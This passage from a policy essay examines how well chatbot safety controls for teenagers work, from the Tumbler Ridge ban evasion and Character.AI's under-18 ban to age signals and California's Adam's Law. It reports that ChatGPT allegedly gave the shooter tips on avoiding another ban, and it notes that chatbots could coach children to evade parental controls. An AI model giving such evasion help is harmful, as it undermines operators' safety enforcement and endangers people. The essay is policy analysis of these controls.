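A company can also ban one person instead of a country. On 10 February 2026, an attacker in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, but says she evaded the ban by using a second one.

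O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an automated system had flagged the first account and human reviewers had then examined it. According to the letter, OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy. It did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence, its threshold for a referral.

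OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found the attacker's second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police. The letter does not give the date she opened that account. OpenAI failed to recognise a returning user at sign-up if she opened it after the ban, or failed to connect two existing accounts if she already had it. In either case, the ban was an account-level control and did not cover her second account.

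In September 2026, the magazine *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had given the Tumbler Ridge shooter tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). The reporter was still waiting for answers from OpenAI when Vennavally-Rao (2026) covered the story in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

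OpenAI changed its referral rules in stages, and some of the changes seem to predate the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with mental health, behavioural and policing experts "several months ago". Under its new criteria, OpenAI can treat a user as an imminent risk even if they haven't discussed a target, method or time. It would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under these rules. After the attack, OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of its automated systems' thresholds.

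Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which the company denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). This dispute concerns what OpenAI did with information it already had, not whether its ban held. OpenAI's description of events does not establish that the ban or the second account contributed to the attack, or that a ban the attacker could not evade would have prevented it.

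### From one case to a rate

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a banned user could have a second ChatGPT account and that OpenAI's detection system could miss it, but not how often this happens. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 people and 2,000 of them try to come back. If the system stops 95% of those 2,000, 100 still return, and any one of them could end up in the news. If it stops only 5%, 1,900 return, but the public might still hear of just one.

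The cases that become public also tend to be those with the worst outcomes. OpenAI found the banned user's second account because the police had named its owner. Police do not name banned users who return and never commit a crime, so known cases undercount returning users and make them look more dangerous than they usually are.

People who accept a ban are even harder to count. Someone who gives up after losing an account does not trigger a detection system or appear in police files or news stories. The known cases could look the same whether 9,000 or 1,000 of the 10,000 banned users gave up. Even the company would know only that it has not caught a banned user returning. That user might have stopped using chatbots, moved to a competitor or opened an undetected account.

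A company with two independent ways of finding returning users could estimate how many it has missed. Suppose one method finds 200 users and the other finds 150, with 60 on both lists. The second method found 60 of the 200 users on the first list, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all returning users, there are 150 ÷ 0.3 = 500 of them. The two methods together found 290, which leaves 210 undetected. The real number would probably be higher, because users careful enough to escape one method are likely to escape the other. O'Leary's letter includes no such estimate and no count of the returning users OpenAI had caught.

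### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI barred a whole age group from open-ended chats, which should provide better evidence about ordinary users than a single case can. Facing several lawsuits over harm to children, the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end these chats for under-18s by 25 November, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. Teenagers kept their accounts, and the company planned to let them make videos, stories and streams with its characters instead.

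Character.AI's earlier age limits relied on the age a user gave. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of young people's use of the service, describes enforcement as weak and false ages as easy to enter. To enforce its ban on minors in character chats, Character.AI introduced a model that inferred a user's age from the characters they chose to talk to and other data, according to The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Adults whom the model mistook for minors could prove their age through Persona, the company that also runs ChatGPT's age checks.

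The ban was easiest to apply to teenagers who had been honest about their age. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that US state attorneys general counted 2.1 million American accounts with a declared age under 18. *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a total of more than 21.6 million American accounts, also from the states' court filing. If the two figures cover the same accounts, about one in ten had declared a minor's age. If we assume that one in 20 of the rest also belonged to a teenager, that would add almost a million accounts, or about a third of all those held by teenagers, and the ban would reach them only if the model identified them.

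Published figures do not show how teenagers' use changed after the ban. Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the site had about 184 million visits a month when the ban began, and the attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in October 2026. The first figure counts visits rather than people, and both include adults. A count of chats by users the company recognises as minors would not help much either, because it would fall to zero if the company enforced its own rule, even if every teenager had returned with an adult birth date.

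A before-and-after comparison would also have to separate the ban's effect from those of other changes. Use by under-18s had already declined after earlier safety measures, according to Dataconomy's *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users* (2025). The company later added advertisements, tightened the limits on free use and replaced models that users liked, as 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character.ai Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes. Any of these changes could have driven away teenagers and adults.

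Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). But it had been losing money for years, so the bankruptcy is not evidence that the ban emptied the service. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

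### Where the teenagers went

Some teenagers wanted to move to other companion apps, but nobody appears to have measured how many did. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for alternatives after the ban, and smaller developers trying to recruit them. This shows demand for substitutes and a supply of them, but it doesn't give a value for *d*, the share of exposure that moved, because teenagers who asked for a recommendation may not have followed it, and others may have found an app by searching, without asking anyone.

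There is some reason to think the substitutes could be worse. On Seewa.AI, one of the small platforms the Bureau examined, about a third of the photos users uploaded were tagged "intimate". Its operator said a moderation tool had flagged one conversation, out of thousands, as possible child sexual abuse material, but the Bureau did not verify this. An expert told the Bureau that such platforms were "slipping through the cracks" of British online safety law. But the figures do not show how many of the users were teenagers or how many had come from Character.AI. They also include no comparable measure for Character.AI, which would be needed to estimate *r*, the relative harm per hour.

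Reddit is a poor place to find people who stopped using companion chatbots, because those who lose interest have little reason to keep posting.

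## What the record implies for AI services

Since chatbots lack published figures on coverage and displacement, the evidence has to come mostly from web filters, age checks and social media. Applied to chatbots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Opt-in controls reach few users.
2. Account-level controls do not follow a person to another account, device or service.
3. Close substitutes exist.
4. Opt-in controls attached to an account therefore cannot provide much of the protection that teenagers need.

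Low uptake alone would establish the conclusion. If most families used the controls, the conclusion would depend on how many teenagers left the account and what they found elsewhere.

### Uptake

Figures for individual services support the claim that few families use these controls. The Hill reports that parents were monitoring less than 1% of underage Snapchat users with the app's own tools, and an even smaller share on Discord, a chat service. At the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on, according to anonymous sources quoted by Social Media Today.

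Parents report much higher use. In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute and the polling company Ipsos, 47% said they made full use of the parental controls available to them (Greenfield, 2025). Both kinds of figure could be right, since a parent who sets a bedtime on a phone is using parental controls even without linking an account on Snapchat. The figures for single services are the better guide to how many parents would use a chatbot's own controls.

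Defaults reach far more people, as the testimony about Instagram's tools suggested. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* reports that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds in the United States have stayed within the default restrictions of Instagram's Teen Accounts.

Many of that 97% may have kept the settings because teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them. The figure also presumably leaves out teenagers whom Instagram takes for adults, so it does not measure how much of the age group the restrictions cover. If a quarter of 13- to 15-year-olds on Instagram had accounts with an adult age, the restrictions would cover about 73% of the age group (0.75 × 0.97).

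### What a teenager loses by leaving the account

Teenagers lose less by switching accounts to escape an account-level control on a chatbot than on a social network, where their friends are. A chatbot gives much the same answer to a question about photosynthesis on a new account as on an old one.

Saved history gives users a reason to stay with their existing account. A chatbot that draws on months of earlier conversations may be more useful, or better company, than one that starts from nothing, as it would on another service or in a second account on the same one. Memory therefore discourages some circumvention as well as displacement. The effect should be strongest among the heaviest users, who have the most history to lose. But saved history also gives them a reason to get the existing account reclassified as an adult's, perhaps with an older sibling's help, because then they keep everything.

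From July 2027, California's Adam's Law will require companion chatbots to switch off memory of past conversations for children by default, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). That may reduce emotional attachment, but teenagers whose chatbots keep no memory also lose less by switching to a rival.

Some protections don't depend on the account, because companies train and instruct their models to behave in certain ways with everyone. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists instructions for how ChatGPT should treat adult users, which include avoiding behaviour that could contribute to risk, harm or illegal activity. A teenager who escapes teen mode therefore still gets the safeguards in the adult version.

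The biggest difference between a chatbot and a pornography site is that a chatbot can still protect a teenager who gets past the age check, while the site has no protection left. The more protection a company builds into the model, the less it matters if a teenager escapes teen mode. This approach has a limit, because adults may legitimately want things that are unsuitable for a 14-year-old, such as sexual roleplay. A company can refuse to coach anyone in self-harm without knowing their age, but it needs to know users' ages to allow sexual roleplay only for adults.

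### Rival chatbots and open-weight models

Free substitutes are easy to find. Among American teenagers who use chatbots, 59% use ChatGPT, 23% Google's Gemini and 20% Meta AI, according to eMarketer's *Nearly half of teens use AI chatbots at least once a week*, which cites the Pew Research Center. These figures total more than 100%, so some teenagers already use more than one chatbot and would not have to search for an alternative if a parent restricted ChatGPT.

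Moving to a rival does not necessarily make a teenager less safe. A large competitor may have its own teen protections, though a small companion app may have almost none. Teenagers who want homework help can use nearly any chatbot, but the closest substitutes for companionship are the apps whose barriers did poorly in tests.

Open-weight models do not require an account. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with a capable computer can download and run a model without age prediction or alerts to a parent. A skilled user can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Few teenagers are likely to go to this trouble. The more common risk is probably that a small company puts such a model behind a simple website, where casual users can reach an unprotected chatbot without any technical work.

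The premise about substitutes therefore holds for ordinary tasks but is weaker for a long-running relationship with one chatbot. No one has measured how harmful the substitutes are.

### Opt-in and default controls compared

The accounting formula shows why coverage matters, although every input in this comparison is an assumption. If an opt-in control covers 10% of teenagers' exposure to harm from chatbots, nobody evades it, and it prevents all the harm it covers, it removes 10% of the total harm. A default control that covers 90% of exposure but prevents only 30% of the covered harm removes 27% (0.9 × 0.3).

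The 30% could arise in many ways. A teen mode differs from a block, because it aims to make an hour of use safer instead of ending it. Suppose that 60% of the covered exposure stays in teen mode, which halves the harm. Another 20% continues through circumvention and 20% moves to other services, both as harmful as before. The harm prevented is then

1 − (0.6 × 0.5) − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3

The table changes only the harm per hour on the substitute services.

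| Assumed harm per hour on substitutes, relative to before | Removed by the default, 90% coverage | Removed by an opt-in control with the same responses, 10% coverage | Removed by a perfect opt-in control that nobody evades, 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 3% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | Harm rises by 9% | Harm rises by 1% | 10% |

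The leaky default reduces harm more than even a perfect opt-in control until the substitutes are almost twice as harmful as the original. No real control is perfect, so the middle columns are a fairer comparison. In those columns, the default has nine times the effect of the opt-in control, whether the effect is good or bad. A company that turns on protections for everyone therefore has more reason to avoid driving teenagers away by, for instance, refusing harmless questions about anatomy.

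Higher uptake would narrow the gap. If the 47% of parents in the Ipsos survey meant 47% coverage, an opt-in control would need to prevent 57% of the covered harm to match the default's 27%. The default's assumed 90% coverage may also be too high. The reported 12% miss rate for ChatGPT's age prediction would put coverage at 88% if it applied to all teenage users, and use without logging in could lower that further.

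### Average harm and catastrophic misuse

A control that removes 27% of the harm to teenagers is worth having, even though most of the harm remains. The same is true for rare and terrible outcomes. A safeguard that prevented three of every ten suicides linked to chatbots would be worth having too.

Catastrophic misuse is different because a single success can cause a disaster, such as when a chatbot helps someone make a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Suppose 20 people seriously want such help, and an account-level control independently has a 90% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that at least one gets through is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the control has a 99% chance of stopping each person, it is still 18%. Real attackers would do better, because they can try more than once and learn from one another.

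Most of these people are likely to be adults, so parental controls and teen modes do not apply to them. Bans on individuals do, but the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case shows how a ban can fail. Bans can still help alongside other safeguards. If they led half of the 20 to give up, the 18% would fall to about 10%. But protection against the rest would have to come from safeguards that apply to every account, such as a model that refuses to give the help and monitoring of all users for dangerous requests.

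Even those safeguards protect only the company's own service. If an open-weight model could give the same help, a determined user would have no reason to defeat the safeguards. The risk depends on the least protected model that is capable enough, so it is a problem for whoever decides to release such a model.

The distinction also matters for emotional harm, because an age-based control leaves adults unprotected even when it works perfectly. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, finds documented cases among both adults and minors, and recommends reducing extreme harms for all users.

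### Friction, reassurance and privacy

The record partly supports defenders' argument that controls that can be circumvented still protect younger and casual users by adding a little friction. In the British survey, younger children had more trouble getting past age checks, and about a third of the children asked to prove their age gave up. With chatbots, however, casual users may not be most at risk, since JCOTS associates the emerging harms especially with sustained, longer-term use. If most of the harm falls on a few heavy users, friction may prevent little of it.

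Parental controls may also be worth offering whatever their average effect. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* reports that Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called them "just one piece of the puzzle" when ChatGPT introduced them. A family in which the teenager agrees to the limits may benefit as much as gamblers who ask to be excluded. But a company cannot use the existence of these tools as evidence that its teenage users are safe. In September 2025, OpenAI described parental controls as the most reliable option for families until age prediction was ready, but the controls did nothing for families who had not linked accounts.

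Critics add that controls can give parents false assurance. Child-safety specialists inside Meta had long warned the company against relying on such features because people seldom used them, according to The Washington Post's *Meta says its parental controls protect kids. But hardly anyone uses them*. Parents can make a similar mistake if they link an account and assume that it covers everything their child does. The evidence that parents become less watchful is thin. In Australia, more parents were unaware of their child's social media use after the ban, but the change had other possible explanations.

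A company could reduce this risk by telling parents plainly what a link does not cover. By January 2028, Adam's Law will require operators to test whether parents and children can find and use the safety features. It would also be useful to ask the parents in those tests whether they think the controls apply when their child is logged out.

The most serious objection to stronger controls is that identity checks reduce everyone's privacy and keep some adults out. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, Tsukayama (2026) argues in *A.B. 1043’s Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* that lawmakers can make the internet safer without sacrificing privacy and free speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor, opposes every legal mandate to check ages online (*Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*). In one experiment, about three-quarters of the adults abandoned a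 standard government ID check, which supports the concern about keeping adults out.

A company that responds by excluding teenagers can also harm them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping these users, but a ban would still deprive them of real benefits. How much privacy users lose depends on how the company checks age. A service that receives only confirmation that someone is between 13 and 15 holds much less personal information than one that checks a passport.

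### Age signals from devices and app stores

Several US states want the app store or operating system to establish a user's age once and share the result with apps. An age-based control could then follow a teenager between accounts on the same device. Texas and California have taken different approaches.

The Texas law requires app stores to verify ages by "commercially reasonable methods" and to link each minor's account to a parent's, according to Biometric Update's *App store age verification law back on in Texas*. The parent must approve downloads and purchases. In principle, this makes a parent's involvement compulsory, but it applies to getting the app, not to the conversations that follow.

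Texas's app store age verification law is in force while the courts decide whether it is constitutional. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment (JURIST, *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law*, 2025). The judge compared it to making bookstores check every customer's age at the door, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. An appeals court lifted the block and wrote in June 2026 that Texas would probably win (Bloomberg Government, *Texas App Store Injunction Remains Blocked, Fifth Circuit Says*, 2026). In July the Supreme Court allowed the law to operate during the lawsuits (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). Utah and Louisiana passed similar laws that were due to take effect in 2026 (Mobile Marketing Reads, *Federal judge halts Texas App Store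 age verification law*).

California's Digital Age Assurance Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*. Operating systems will have to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that an app must ask for the user's age bracket when the user downloads and launches it. Minors fall into three brackets, divided at ages 13 and 16, and all adults share a fourth. A developer that receives this information can no longer claim not to know the user's age range.

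The age signal is only as accurate as the age entered on the device. If a parent sets up a child's phone, the age will probably be right. If a teenager sets it up and enters an older birth date, every app receives the wrong age unless the operating system checks it. When a child borrows an adult's tablet, apps receive the adult's age.

The signal can also be missing when someone opens a chatbot in a browser. The operator must then meet a separate California standard, for which the attorney general is still finalising the rules. The draft rules allow facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the user is a minor, but not self-declaration. A teenager could therefore face a stricter check on a chatbot's website than in its app. In August, the legislature also passed a bill that exempts open-source operating systems from the signal requirement (Slashdot's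 *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* (2026)).

For pornography sites, Brown and colleagues expect device-based checks to reduce circumvention by VPN, because the device would send its user's age wherever the connection appeared to come from. The checks would not stop people moving to sites that ignore the signal, nor would they stop chatbot users moving to services that ignore it.

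### Which leak each remedy closes

The remedies address different failures, so a remedy that works well against one may do nothing about another.

| Remedy | Failure it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Protective defaults | Nobody switched the control on | Teenagers the service takes for adults; other services |
| Device or app-store age signals | False birth dates and second accounts in apps | Browsers, borrowed devices, wrong ages at setup, apps that ignore the signal |
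| Legal duties on services without protections | Noncompliance, and the displacement it makes possible | Services that regulators cannot reach; models people run themselves |
| Notice to parents | Unlinking or a crisis that no parent knows about | Teenagers with no linked parent; use outside the account |
| Safeguards for every user | Logged-out use, second accounts, false ages; harm to adults | Rival services; content suitable only for adults |

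Adam's Law combines most of these. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 after what the bill's authors describe as coaching by ChatGPT (Senator Steve Padilla's office's *A Victory for Children*). The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do rather than by how companies market them, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Operators must either determine every user's age or apply the child protections to everyone.

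Unlike the usual parental controls, the law's restrictions apply by default. An operator must turn off memory and push notifications for a child and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. A teenager without a linked parent would therefore get the strictest version, so unlinking would not remove the limits as it does ChatGPT's quiet hours.

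The time limit applies separately to each operator, across all the companion chatbots it controls, so a teenager who uses three companies' chatbots could spend two hours a day on each. Legislators could prevent this only by having companies or devices share records of use, which would reveal more about users than an age bracket does.

Whether a parent is notified still depends partly on whether the parent's and child's accounts are linked. If an operator identifies a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Only the crisis line can help a teenager with no linked parent. If the operator learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, whether or not the accounts are linked, but this duty applies only after the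 child has been injured.

The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to get around parental controls or conceal their use. This places no burden on adults and addresses a weakness that pornography sites and web filters don't have, since they can't advise users on how to defeat them.

Duties on individual companies work only if they extend to the services teenagers turn to when shut out elsewhere. JCOTS counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and Colorado's law covers any publicly available conversational AI service. If chatbots follow the pattern of pornography sites, large companies will comply first, and regulators will need to reach small services before those services become the default alternative.

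Independent auditors will check operators' compliance in California, but their reports will be confidential. Operators must publicly describe how they identify children, but only at a high level. From 2028 the attorney general will publish an annual summary. If the summary included each service's figures on detection, linked accounts and alerts, it would fill the gaps in OpenAI's disclosures.
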